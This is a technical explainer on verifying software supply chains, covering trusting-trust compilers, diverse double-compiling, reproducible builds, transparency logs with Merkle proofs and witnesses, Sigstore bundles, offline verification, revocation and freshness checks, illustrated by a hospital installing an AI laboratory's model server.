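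Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in his Turing Award lecture. His compiler adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. It also recognises when it is compiling its own source code and adds both behaviours to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source. Reading that source reveals nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler produces another malicious one.

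David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, which he sets out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its published source, and $T$ a second compiler of unrelated origin. Write $C(s)$ for the program that a compiler $C$ makes from $s$. In the simplest case, where $A$ is supposed to have compiled itself, the test goes as follows:

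1. Compile $s$ with $A$ and check that the result is identical to $A$.
2. Compile $s$ with $T$ to get a new compiler, $B = T(s)$. Its bytes will differ from those of $A$, but it should behave as $s$ specifies.
3. Compile $s$ with $B$ and compare $B(s)$ with $A$.

If $A$ is a faithful build of $s$, then $A$ and $B$ are two builds of the same program and give the same output for the same input. So $B(s) = A(s) = A$, bit for bit. If $A$ contains Thompson's trick, $B(s)$ will lack it and will not match $A$, unless $T$ has a matching back door.

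$T$ can be slow and old, as long as it compiles $s$ correctly. The compilers must also give the same output every time, or a harmless difference will look like an attack. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read that source. After a compiler passes, rebuilders can share it with much less risk.

### What a rebuild catches and what it repeats

A rebuild is most useful when the source is clean but the build machine is compromised. The poisoned cache at TanStack is an example. SLSA notes that a clean rebuild would not match the output of a poisoned build. The hospital could also avoid the original build machine by installing the rebuilder's copy.

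OSS Rebuild works separately from the maintainer's upload, so a malicious release may reach users before anyone has rebuilt it. To prevent this, a registry or a hospital would have to wait for the rebuild result before accepting a new version.

If the source is malicious, an honest rebuilder will produce the same malicious program. A match would therefore have given false comfort about the keyv release, because the intruder had changed the main branch. It would also have given false comfort about XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. An attacker spent about three years gaining control of that project, then hid part of a back door in the published source and put the trigger only in the release archive that Debian built from. According to Suozzo, the compromised package was fully reproducible.

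The XZ attack led Suozzo's team to monitor builds as well as compare their results. Their system records downloads, running programs and the files those programs open. In the XZ build, it shows a test file being opened although tests were switched off, and a simple text utility writing a kind of file that only compilers should produce. Suozzo calls this glaring, though "maybe with the benefit of hindsight". The team now compares recordings of successive versions, since most releases change the build very little.

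### One verdict in place of many records

The hospital could end up with build records, source attestations and rebuild results for model-server and for every library inside it. Few organisations have the staff to check them all. SLSA's Verification Summary Attestation lets a trusted verifier check the records for them against a written policy and sign a single statement, which gives the artifact's digest, the policy, whether the artifact passed and which SLSA levels it reached.

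The hospital then needs only to have the verifier's key and compare digests, without keeping up with the many build platforms and their formats. The verifier can also examine records that the laboratory will not publish, such as those for private source code.

In return, the hospital trusts the verifier to check properly and choose a suitable policy. A pass also reflects what was known on the day, so the hospital needs a way to learn about problems found later. If many hospitals rely on one verifier, a mistake by that verifier affects all of them.

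The signer's independence matters as much for a summary as for the underlying records. A laboratory can self-issue a summary about its own program. An outside verifier that has seen only the laboratory's records is in much the same position as the auditor with the spreadsheet. SLSA's format allows but does not require the verifier to list the records it used. Without that list, the hospital cannot tell whether they included one from an independent rebuild.

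## Transparency logs and the parties that watch them

The checks described so far start from the copy the hospital received. If an attacker steals a signing key, signs a malicious version of model-server and sends it only to this hospital, the laboratory never sees the signature, so it cannot object.

Something similar happened to websites in 2011, when an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities are companies that sign certificates linking websites to their public keys, and browsers rely on those signatures. The intruder issued certificates for sites that had never requested them, including one that covered every Google subdomain. Browsers accepted that certificate because DigiNotar's signature on it was valid. For weeks somebody used it to pose as Google and intercept traffic, almost all of it from users in Iran. Google could not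 object because only the victims' browsers had received the certificate.

According to *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's report on the breach (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew of, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It had missed the Google certificate, which came to light on 28 August when somebody posted its contents publicly. Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses had checked with DigiNotar's server whether that certificate was still valid, which gives a very rough idea of the number of victims.

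The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates and could not rule out others. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the servers that the intruder had taken over, and the investigators found signs of tampering, so a log with no suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened. Outside audits had not prevented the breach. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard. But nobody outside the company had a reliable list of the certificates it had signed.

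Certificate Transparency provides a public record of certificates. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Browsers can then refuse any certificate that arrives without timestamps. To get those browsers to accept a rogue Google certificate, someone has to log it, where Google can see it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs do not themselves prevent bad certificates, but they let the people named in certificates find out about them.

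A log operator could still delete an awkward entry, as DigiNotar's intruder did with database records. Outsiders need a cheap way to notice.

### The Merkle tree

A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each digest is computed from the two digests below it. The root digest at the top depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes it.

Both versions of Certificate Transparency, RFC 6962 and its replacement RFC 9162, build the tree in the same way. With $H$ for the hash function as before, write $D_n$ for a list of $n$ entries $d_0, \dots, d_{n-1}$, and $\Vert$ for joining two strings, this time without a space. A single entry has the digest

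$$\mathrm{MTH}(\{d_0\}) = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\Vert\, d_0).$$

For a longer list, let $k$ be the largest power of two smaller than $n$. Split the list after the first $k$ entries, compute the digest of each part, and combine them:

$$\mathrm{MTH}(D_n) = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\Vert\, \mathrm{MTH}(D[0:k]) \,\Vert\, \mathrm{MTH}(D[k:n])).$$

The first byte distinguishes entries from the digests above them. Without it, somebody could join two neighbouring digests and claim the result was an entry in the log. Its digest would match a real one in the tree, so a proof for the invented entry could succeed.

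A log with eight entries has this tree, where each label gives the range of entries that the digest covers:

```
                    0-7
               /           \
           0-3               4-7
          /    \            /    \
       0-1     2-3       4-5     6-7
       / \     / \       / \     / \
      0   1   2   3     4   5   6   7
```

Suppose entry 5 is the build record for model-server. The hospital has the record and trusts the root digest, and it wants to know whether the record is in the log. The log operator sends it an inclusion proof, a list of three digests: leaf 4, node 6-7 and node 0-3. With $h$ for a digest in the tree, the hospital computes

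$$
\begin{aligned}
h_5 &= H(\texttt{0x00} \,\Vert\, d_5)\\
h_{4\text{-}5} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\Vert\, h_4 \,\Vert\, h_5)\\
h_{4\text{-}7} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\Vert\, h_{4\text{-}5} \,\Vert\, h_{6\text{-}7})\\
h_{0\text{-}7} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\Vert\, h_{0\text{-}3} \,\Vert\, h_{4\text{-}7})
\end{aligned}
$$

and compares the last value with the root. If they match, the record is in the log, because faking a match would require breaking the hash function. The hospital never sees the other seven entries.

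The entry's position, written in binary, determines which digest goes on the left. Position 5 is 101. Reading from the right, a 1 means the supplied digest goes on the left and a 0 means it goes on the right. This rule works for a full tree like this one, and the standard gives a slightly longer procedure for trees of other sizes.

A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose an outsider saved the root, node 0-3, when the log had four entries. To show that the eight-entry log still begins with the same four entries, the operator sends one digest, node 4-7. The outsider computes $H(\texttt{0x01} \,\Vert\, h_{0\text{-}3} \,\Vert\, h_{4\text{-}7})$ and compares it with the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2, the new tree would contain a different node 0-3, and the operator could not find a digest that connects the old root to the new one.

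An outsider needs the digests of nodes 0-3, 4-5 and 6-7 to check a log's growth from six entries to eight. The outsider first combines 0-3 with 4-5 and checks that this gives the old root, then adds 6-7 and checks that all three together give the new root.

Each doubling of the log adds about one digest to an inclusion proof. For two billion entries, $\log_2(2 \times 10^9)$ is about 30.9, so a proof needs at most 31 digests, or 992 bytes at 32 bytes each. Downloading the digests of all the entries would take 64 gigabytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more digest than an inclusion proof.

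### Checkpoints and split views

These proofs are only as good as the root digest they lead to, which the hospital gets from a checkpoint. This is the log's signed statement of its size and root digest at one moment. The documentation of a witness program on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for software in the Go language, includes one from Google's log of software for its Pixel phones. Shortened, and with the log's identifier put into words, it looks like this:

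```
log:        Android binary transparency
size:       611
root:       2GZ1zmS5VkfU...
signed by:  pixel_transparency_log
            ArmoredWitness-small-breeze
            ArmoredWitness-autumn-wood
```

The last two signatures come from outside parties because the log's own signature does not stop its operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show the hospital a tree that includes an entry for a malicious model-server, and show everyone else a tree without it. Each tree would have a signed checkpoint, valid inclusion proofs, and consistency proofs linking it to its own earlier versions. This is a split view, and neither the hospital nor the laboratory could detect it alone.

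Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the weakness but leave remedies outside the scope of their standard. They write that, for now, each log has to be treated as a trusted third party. That is odd for a system meant to reduce trust in certificate authorities, although a deception now has to involve the log as well as the authority.

A witness can close most of this gap with very little work. For each log, it stores the latest checkpoint it has signed. When the log operator sends a new checkpoint with a consistency proof, the witness checks that the new tree extends the old one, then countersigns the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one. It doesn't read or evaluate the entries. An honest witness that has signed one version of the log will not sign a conflicting version.

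### How many witnesses

Suppose the hospital accepts a checkpoint only if at least $k$ out of $N$ named witnesses have signed it, and the monitors that read the log apply the same rule. To maintain a split view, the operator needs $k$ signatures on the hospital's checkpoint and $k$ on the monitors' conflicting one. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two groups of witnesses that sign. Together they cannot contain more than $N$ witnesses, so the number that belong to both is

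$$|A \cap B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cup B| \ \ge\ 2k - N.$$

An honest witness will not sign two conflicting checkpoints. If $k$ of $N$ witnesses must sign each checkpoint, the operator needs at least $2k - N$ dishonest or compromised witnesses to get both signed. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, it needs four. With a threshold of five, it needs none, because it could show one checkpoint to five honest witnesses and the other to the remaining five, and all ten would sign.

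A higher threshold makes the log more vulnerable to outages. At seven out of ten, the operator can still publish with three witnesses offline. At ten out of ten, deceiving the hospital would require corrupting every witness, but the operator couldn't publish if even one were offline.

The hospital and the monitors can also use different thresholds. If the hospital requires signatures from $k$ of the $N$ witnesses and the monitors require $m$, the two sets overlap by at least $k + m - N$ witnesses. In the guide *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda, who develops several of these tools, gives an example in which users need signatures from three of ten witness operators. He writes that monitors then need eight, because seven might not include any of the users' three. Eight guarantees an overlap of only one, so a single corrupt witness could be enough to let the log show each side a different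 version.

The formula counts signing keys, but several keys may belong to people who would act together. Valsorda's demonstration accepts any two of three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and his organisation, Geomys, which also runs the log. Since $2 \times 2 - 3 = 1$, Geomys could in principle create a split view by itself, by showing one version of the log to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, then signing both with its own witness. Anyone who compared the two checkpoints would catch it, but a user who wants protection from a log's operator should not count that operator's witness.

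According to a description published by CHAINS, a research project at the Swedish university KTH, the open-source logging system Sigsum is designed on the assumption that an attacker holds the signer's secret key, runs the log, and controls "a few (not too many)" of the witnesses. For example, four would be too many if there were ten witnesses and a threshold of seven.

### Witnessing today

The software for witnessing works and costs little to run, but few witnesses are ready for serious use.

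Google's TrustFabric team developed an early network called OmniWitness. It covered the logs of Go, Sigsum, Sigstore and Android, among others, according to Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network*. Participants struggled to keep their software and lists of logs up to date. The newer Witness Network publishes shared lists, which witnesses load automatically.

Several participants still offer only testing or staging witnesses, which are meant for trials. Transparency.dev describes Google's production witness as still in preparation. IPng, a Swiss network operator, is still building its production witness and has no launch date, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. Its staging witness has handled 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs in load tests, so capacity does not seem to be the obstacle. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs"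 and says that nobody is paged during an outage.

Sigsum has a production policy, which Rudberg (2026) describes in *Named policies for Sigsum* as a built-in list of two logs and three witnesses. Users select it by name instead of copying keys from a web page. The file-encryption tool age uses it for its releases. Three companies run the witnesses, but all have the same parent company. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. There are probably fewer than ten unrelated production witnesses available now.

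### Logs in use

Go's checksum database is the simplest of the working logs. When a programmer first downloads a Go module (a package of reusable code), Go's tools save its digest and compare later downloads with it. This doesn't protect the programmer if the first download was malicious. Google therefore logs the name, version and digest of every module that passes through its download service. The `go get` command checks an inclusion proof for each module before accepting it.

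An attacker who wants to give one hospital a special version of a module must now put that version's digest in the public log, where the module's author can see it. Authors do not need to manage keys, because the statement comes from Google and describes what Google received. The statement is third-party evidence that everyone gets the same file, but it does not describe how the file was built.

Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records signatures and shows whether a build record was signed during the ten minutes when its certificate was valid. An entry identifies the workflow and repository behind a signature and the digest of what was signed. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares the log to a bulletin board where anyone can post, nobody can take a post down, and readers have to judge for themselves what to believe.

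Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version of the Rekor log. Version 2 stores its tree as small static files called tiles, which are cheap to serve and easy to copy. Each log now covers a limited period and has its own address. A separate service supplies the signed time, which version 1 returned along with its proofs. Sigstore removed the search index because it had never guaranteed the index was complete. Sigstore promised to build witnessing into version 2 "soon", so the new log did not have it at launch.

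Sigstore originally planned to move everyone to version 2 automatically, but in July 2026 it said that its public service would keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". The switch would break some older client programs, as will the industry's coming move to signatures that resist quantum computers, and Sigstore would rather not disrupt its users twice. Version 2 is in production, and projects that manage their own signing can choose it, but most users will have to wait for any benefit from its witnessing.

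The internet standard by Birkholz and colleagues extends the idea to signed statements about anything in a supply chain. It comes from the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group. An issuer sends a signed statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and any other conditions in its published policy, adds the statement to its log, and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof that accompanies the statement, so a relying party can check the proof without contacting the service. In the standard's sample receipt, the log has eight entries and the proof has three digests.

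Both parts of this system became Proposed Standards, the first level of the internet standards track, in June 2026. Birkholz and colleagues define the roles and rules, and *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the receipt format. Certificate Transparency version 2.0 has only experimental status.

The SCITT standard requires a service to register its own policy in its log, so auditors can repeat the checks that applied on any given day. It also forbids split views but lets each service decide how to prevent them, for example with trusted hardware or an agreement protocol among several machines. A hospital that receives a SCITT receipt should ask which method the service uses, because the log may have no witnesses.

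| System | What an entry records | Who adds entries | What the user's software checks | Protection against split views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certificate Transparency** | A website's certificate | Mostly certificate authorities, though anyone may | A signed promise to log the certificate | None in the standard |
| **Go checksum database** | A module's name, version and digest | Google | An inclusion proof | OmniWitness covered this log |
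| **Rekor** | A signature and the signer's identity | Anyone who signs through Sigstore | An inclusion proof, usually stored with the file | OmniWitness covered Sigstore; built-in witnessing planned for version 2 |
| **SCITT** | Any signed statement about an artifact | Issuers that meet the service's policy, or clients on their behalf | A receipt | Required, but the service chooses the method |

### Somebody has to read it

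Valsorda compares logs without monitoring to backups that nobody ever restores. A rogue Google certificate could have sat in a public log for weeks if nobody had read the logs. The hospital's software would verify the inclusion proof for a malicious model-server as readily as for a good one, because the proof shows only that the entry is in the log.

A monitor reads every new entry and looks for ones that should not be there. The open-source program rekor-monitor does this for Rekor. It checks that the log has only grown since the last visit, then searches the new entries for identities its user specified. Trail of Bits, the security company that prepared the program for production, describes the intended user in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* as a maintainer who publishes signed packages. The maintainer gets a notification if their repository signs something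 unexpectedly.

TanStack's maintainers learned of the attack on their packages from outsiders. A monitor that read Rekor continuously could have warned them sooner, but the only suspicious thing in the log would have been the releases themselves, and only the maintainers knew that they had not made a release that evening.

A monitor also has to run often enough. GHAPPIER was the latest version of its package for almost 36 minutes, so an hourly monitor could have missed the whole period. Trail of Bits made rekor-monitor available as a ready-made GitHub workflow, which is convenient for maintainers. But an intruder who takes over a maintainer's GitHub account, as happened with keyv, may be able to turn off a monitor that runs under that account. The alert should go somewhere the account does not control.

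Many maintainers will never set up a monitor. For Go, services such as GopherWatch send an email whenever a new version of a module appears in the log. Trail of Bits proposed a similar service for Rekor as a next step. Its users would have to trust it not to omit entries, because they could only check by downloading the whole log. Developers are working on indexes that come with proofs of completeness, and Valsorda expects his group's version to be ready for production before the end of 2026.

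Witnesses help check that monitors and users see the same log. Monitors and users also need a recent checkpoint, because an operator could hide new entries by serving an old one.

Privacy can make monitoring harder. Log entries are permanent and usually public, so an issuer may prefer to log only the digest of a sensitive statement, which SCITT allows. The digest still commits the issuer to one version of the statement, but monitors cannot read the statement itself. An attacker may still be able to guess what was hashed. Valsorda decided against logging plain digests of email addresses because an attacker could hash millions of likely addresses and look for matches. A laboratory's compute total would be even easier to guess if the rest of the statement were predictable. The laboratory could prevent this by adding a long random value to the statement before hashing it, then giving the regulator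 both the statement and the value.

### Logged and false

Suppose a laboratory registers its signed compute total with a transparency service, and both a regulator and the laboratory's investors accept only statements with a receipt from that service. The laboratory then can't give the regulator a low figure and the investors a high one without leaving both in the log. If it later publishes a corrected total, the original stays in the log.

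The log records the date a statement was registered. This shows that the statement existed by then, which prevents backdating, but the laboratory could have trained the model months earlier and signed the statement that day. According to Birkholz and colleagues, relying parties cannot assume that statements appear in the order in which their issuers made them, unless the service's policy guarantees it.

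The log also contains no evidence that the total is correct. Birkholz and colleagues write that issuers can make false statements, on purpose or by accident, and that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". The transparency service checks who signed the statement and whether it meets the policy. Witnesses check only that new entries were added to the log without changing old ones. A false total would get a valid receipt and a full set of countersignatures.

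Certificate Transparency catches false entries because somebody outside the certificate authority knows the truth. Google, for example, knows which certificates it requested. Similarly, a package's maintainer knows which releases were intentional. But only the laboratory knows the true compute total, and it is also the party under suspicion. An outside monitor could notice only that the figure was implausibly low for a model of that size or contradicted an earlier statement.

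Issuers can also choose what to register. If relying parties refuse any statement without a receipt, as Birkholz and colleagues recommend, the laboratory must log whatever it wants others to accept. But it can still leave out anything it would rather not discuss. If it never mentions a second training run, for example, witnesses and monitors will find no trace of that run in the log.

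## What can be verified offline and what needs a live outside record

Suppose the hospital runs model-server on a network with no internet connection, a common precaution for machines that hold patient records. An engineer downloads the program elsewhere, copies it to a drive with a small file called a Sigstore bundle, and carries the drive in. The hospital's server must then do offline verification, using only the files on the drive and keys it obtained beforehand.

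### Inside a Sigstore bundle

A bundle collects the material for checking one signature. For the build of model-server that started at 14:02, it would look roughly like this, with the cryptography put into words:

```
envelope:     the build record for model-server-2.1.tar.gz,
              with the signature on it
certificate:  a public key for lab/model-server, workflow "release",
              valid from 14:08 to 14:18
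log entry:    a copy of what Rekor recorded, its position in the log,
              an inclusion proof and a checkpoint
timestamp:    a timestamping service saw the signature at 14:09
```

Sigstore deliberately leaves the root keys out of the bundle. Its *Spec*, the design document for its client software, requires users to get Fulcio's root certificate and the log's public key by another route. Anyone can run a private copy of Sigstore's services, so a forger could supply a bundle in which every signature matched the forger's own keys. A Sigstore user guide also explains that asking a Fulcio server which keys to trust is pointless if someone has compromised that server. The hospital should already have a "trusted root" file that lists the right keys and the period when each is valid.

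The server first verifies the timestamping service's signature on the timestamp. The certificate may have expired years ago, so the server then checks whether it was valid at 14:09, the time in the timestamp. The timestamp covers the signature rather than the program, so it shows that the signature existed by 14:09 but not when anyone wrote the program.

Older bundles may have only a date from Rekor, which is weaker evidence. Sigstore acknowledges that this date came from the log's internal clock and was not part of the Merkle tree, so the operator could have changed it undetected.

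The certificate ties this public key to the release workflow. For a GitHub build, it also contains the permanent ID numbers of the repository and its owner, which would reveal if a name had been reused. The signature shows that the holder of the matching private key signed this exact build record. The server also compares the digest in the record with the digest of the program on the drive.

The server checks that the log entry contains the same signature, certificate and artifact digest as the rest of the bundle. The inclusion proof connects the entry to a root digest, and the log's signature on the checkpoint shows that the root digest came from Rekor. If the server didn't check that signature, a forger could build their own tree and supply a valid inclusion proof for it. According to Corgea's *sigstore-java has a vulnerability with bundle verification*, in 2024 Sigstore's own Java client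 did not reject a bundle whose checkpoint had an invalid signature, though other checks limited the damage.

Offline verification in Sigstore used to be weaker. The client accepted the log's signed promise to include an entry and had to go online to check an inclusion proof. Rekor version 2 returns the proof when the signer uploads the entry, and Sigstore tells signers to keep it with the artifact. A hospital with no network connection can therefore verify that the log included the entry.

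The server also needs the expected digest and identity, because a valid bundle may belong to another program or project. Sigstore's Go library requires programmers to supply both, unless they use options whose names end in "Unsafe".

### What the drive can settle

| Claim about model-server | Can the hospital check it offline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| These bytes match the build record. | Yes | The digest and the signature cover them. |
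| The laboratory's release workflow signed the record. | Yes | The certificate leads back to a root key that the hospital already had. |
| The signature existed by 14:09. | Yes | The timestamping service signed the time. |
| Rekor logged the entry. | Yes, at some time before the bundle reached the drive | The inclusion proof leads to a signed checkpoint. A version 1 bundle may add the log's own date. |
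| Nobody has since reported the signer's account stolen. | No | The report would come after the bundle. |
| Version 2.1 is the newest. | No | A later release leaves the old bundle unchanged. |
| The laboratory has not signed a conflicting record. | No | The other record would have its own bundle. |
| The list of dependencies is complete. | No | The signature covers only what is on the list. |
| The contents of the record are true. | No | The checks would succeed for a false record too. |

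A network connection could help with the account, the newest version and any conflicting record. Even with a connection, the hospital needs someone who observed the build or can repeat it for the last two rows.

The table follows from comparing two histories. In one, the laboratory made the release and nothing else happened. In the other, a thief had control of the account at 14:08, and the laboratory announced this the next morning. Let $B$ be the bundle, $K$ the keys obtained beforehand and $V$ the checking program, which returns yes or no. The drive contains the same $B$ in both histories, so $V(B,K)$ is the same in both. A more sophisticated $V$ would not help because it would have the same inputs.

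An offline check can therefore establish a claim only if the claim is true in every history that could have produced $B$. It can establish that a particular key signed a record, since nobody could have produced the signature without the private key unless they broke the algorithm. It can't establish that nobody signed another record, because a second signature elsewhere would leave the first bundle unchanged. In general, a stored proof can show that something happened, but not that nothing else happened or that nothing has changed since.

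### The stolen account

Revocation means withdrawing trust from a key, an account or an artifact after someone has relied on it. Short-lived certificates mostly remove the need to revoke signing keys, but an attacker who takes over an account can still sign releases in its name. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that account compromise "is not handled by Sigstore", and advises maintainers to use two-factor authentication and to watch the log for signatures they did not make.

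The thief's release will keep passing verification as long as the hospital trusts the same root keys. Sigstore's *Don't Panic*, a guide to recovering from a stolen account, advises relying parties to change their policy. The hospital can remove the account from its list of acceptable signers, but this also rejects every honest release that only this account signed, so the laboratory may have to rebuild those releases and sign them again. The hospital can instead block individual digests, which is more precise but requires knowing every bad one. It can get a list of what the account signed from the public log.

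The timestamp makes it possible to accept the account's signatures from before the theft and reject later ones. Sigstore does this with the keys of its own services. When it marks a key as compromised, it can record the time so that earlier signatures remain valid. To do the same with an account, somebody has to find out when the theft began.

With any of these remedies, the hospital still has to learn of the theft. If every installation goes through one internal gatekeeper, an engineer needs to update only one list, but the disconnected server will accept the thief's release until the engineer carries the update in.

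### Stored evidence about absence and age

Some stored files provide limited evidence of what did not happen. With a checkpoint that has enough witness countersignatures, for example, the hospital can tell offline that the operator has probably not shown a different version of the log to others who require the same countersignatures. But the laboratory could have put two contradictory build records in the same log, and the witnesses would still have signed it. The hospital's inclusion proof covers only one of those records, so it would not reveal the other.

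The hospital should check that the countersignatures are in the file. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists witnessing as a feature of the new log, but Sigstore's launch announcement described it only as planned. Purdue University also runs a monitor that checks that Rekor only grows, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, but an offline hospital would not receive its alerts.

Expiry dates limit how old a statement can get. Suppose a security organisation publishes signed lists of stolen accounts, each of which expires after $L$ days. If the hospital refuses to install anything without a current list, a thief can use a newly stolen account to fool it for at most $L$ days, assuming the next list includes the theft. Somebody has to carry in a new list every week if $L = 7$ and every day if $L = 1$, and people will be tempted to skip a daily chore. The method also depends on the hospital's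 clock, since anyone who can set it back can make an expired list pass as current.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software update systems that uses expiry dates to handle cases where news of an update doesn't reach the user. It covers two attacks that use only genuine signed files. In a rollback attack, an attacker offers a version older than one the user already knew about. In an indefinite freeze attack, an attacker keeps supplying the same old files so that the user never learns of an update.

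The Update Framework (TUF) counters the freeze with a separate signing role called timestamp. Uptane, a standard that adapts TUF for cars, defines it as the role that signs metadata indicating whether the repository has anything new. The repository signs this small file often and sets it to expire quickly. If an attacker withholds newer copies, the user's copy soon expires and the software raises an error. An attacker who controls the connection can still block the update, so an early version of the TUF specification states the aim as "not allowing an inability to update to go unnoticed".

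With a current timestamp file on the drive, the hospital could check offline that 2.1 was the newest version in the repository that morning, but it would have to trust whoever ran the repository. If the laboratory ran it, the laboratory could give other customers 2.2 and keep giving the hospital signed files that listed 2.1 as the latest.

Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its root keys. A change could, for example, require signatures from three of five keyholders in different places and organisations. TUF lets Sigstore revoke a service's key and lets users notice if the keys they receive are out of date. It carries no information about the accounts of the people who sign software.

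NVIDIA's AICR tool signs to Rekor version 2 using settings that it stores locally. According to NVIDIA, if those settings grow old enough, the version 2 log's validity period runs out and the tool falls back to version 1, recording only a warning in its own logs. This can continue only until the TUF timestamp file expires, when the tool has to fetch new settings.

A verifiable map can also prove that something is absent. It is a Merkle tree in which each possible name has one fixed place. The bits of the name's digest give the path from the root, with 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. Nearly all of the $2^{256}$ places are empty, and every empty place has the same known digest. Suppose the security organisation keeps its list of stolen accounts in such a map. To prove that the laboratory's account is not on the list, it sends the hospital the digests of the branches beside the path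 to that account's place. The hospital starts with the digest of an empty place, computes upwards as it would for an inclusion proof, and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, the place is empty. Most of these branches are empty, so the hospital can compute their digests itself, and a proof for a map of two billion accounts needs to include only about thirty digests.

The result applies only to one map as it stood when its operator signed the root. Another organisation may have heard of the theft first, or somebody may have reported it a minute after the signing.

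Sigstore plans an index with proofs for Rekor, and NVIDIA's experience shows why people want one. NVIDIA wanted to find any entries signed under its release identity without its knowledge. Rekor version 1 could not search for that kind of identity, so getting a complete list required reading the whole log. The scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Reading version 2's static files is roughly a hundred times faster, and a single worker can keep up.

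All of these methods rely on a signed, dated statement from someone who could see a whole set, such as a log, a repository or a list of stolen accounts. The hospital can then rule something out within that set, up to that date.

### Asking for a fresh answer

*RFC 9334*, an informational IETF document about devices that report on their own state, describes three ways to tell how recent a signed claim is. These methods also work for other kinds of claims.

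The simplest way to show that a claim is recent is to sign the time along with it. If the signer's clock read $t_s$ at signing and the hospital's clock now reads $t_h$, the hospital accepts the claim when $t_h - t_s$ is below a limit it has chosen. Both clocks have to be right, and the hospital has to trust the signer's. Many secure areas inside processors have no clock and would have to rely on one that the machine's owner controls.

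The second method is a challenge with a random number, called a nonce:

1. The hospital picks an unpredictable number, sends it, and notes the time $t_0$.
2. The signer adds the number to its claims and signs everything together.
3. The hospital receives the reply at $t_1$ and checks the number and the signature.

Nobody could have guessed the number, so nobody could have signed the reply before $t_0$. The signature is therefore at most $t_1 - t_0$ old, and the hospital needed only its own clock to establish this. A stored bundle cannot pass the test because it existed before the hospital chose the number.

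The claims inside a fresh signature may still be old. A device might have measured its software when it started, stored the result, and signed it weeks later when the challenge arrived. If the device measured at $t_v$ and signed at $t_s$, both by its own clock, the measurement is at most

$$(t_1 - t_0) + (t_s - t_v)$$

old. With a reply after two seconds and a reported delay of 40 minutes, that comes to 40 minutes and two seconds. The hospital measured the two seconds itself but has only the device's word for the 40 minutes.

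In the third method, a distributor regularly sends everyone a new identifier, and signers include the latest one in their claims. The hospital accepts a claim if it contains one of the last few identifiers the hospital received. The hospital doesn't have to remember a separate number for each exchange, which helps when thousands of devices report at once. But an attacker who delays the identifiers sent to the hospital can make old claims look fresh. *Epoch Markers* (2026), an IETF draft that develops the idea, calls the distributor an "Epoch Bell".

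None of the three methods removes the gap entirely, because something can change right after the signer replies. The IETF says the aim is only to narrow the gap to what the relying party will accept.

### When the log does not answer

A program that checks a log for an entry can find it, learn that it is absent, or get no answer. The program usually has to return yes or no, so the programmer has to decide which to return when there is no answer. Programmers may be tempted to choose yes, especially after an outage has blocked every installation.

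But an attacker who can replace the hospital's download can often block its messages to the log. If the hospital's software accepts a program whenever it can't reach the log, blocking those messages is enough to defeat the check. Most web browsers had this weakness for years. They accepted a certificate when the certificate authority's server did not reply to a revocation check.

Refusing to install is also risky. An outage at the log would stop the hospital from installing an urgent repair, and an attacker could cause one to keep a known flaw in place. The hospital can avoid most of this risk by requesting from the log only what a bundle can't contain. If the bundle includes an inclusion proof, the hospital can install the repair even while the log is down.

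Information about stolen accounts is harder to store. A sensible rule would be to use the last good answer until it expires, showing a warning in the meantime, and to refuse after that. If answers expired after 24 hours, a short outage would do no harm, and an attacker would have to block the connection for a whole day while the warning was showing.

NVIDIA's signing tool will not sign to the Rekor version 2 log without a timestamping service, because nobody could verify the result later. Its release scripts stop with an error if the settings for the new log are missing, because the signing program would otherwise switch to the old log without warning.

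### A live answer from the wrong party

Suppose a regulator doubts the laboratory's compute total and asks the laboratory's server to confirm it, including a nonce in the request. The server returns the same total with a valid signature. This response is fresh, but it proves only that the laboratory still stands by its figure, not that the figure is correct.

If the concern is tampering by someone outside the laboratory, the regulator can still use the laboratory's server to check whether its account has been stolen and which version is the newest. But the laboratory itself may misstate its compute total, so checking that figure requires a record that somebody else made and kept. In the TanStack case, GitHub's job history was such a record, and it showed that the release runs had failed, which the attestations did not.

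Financial auditors have long dealt with the same problem. To check a company's cash, an auditor can write to the bank, which replies directly to the auditor from its own books. This is called external confirmation. The international auditing standard for this, ISA 505, requires auditors to keep control of the request, including the choice of whom to ask, according to a summary by Ciferi, an auditing website.

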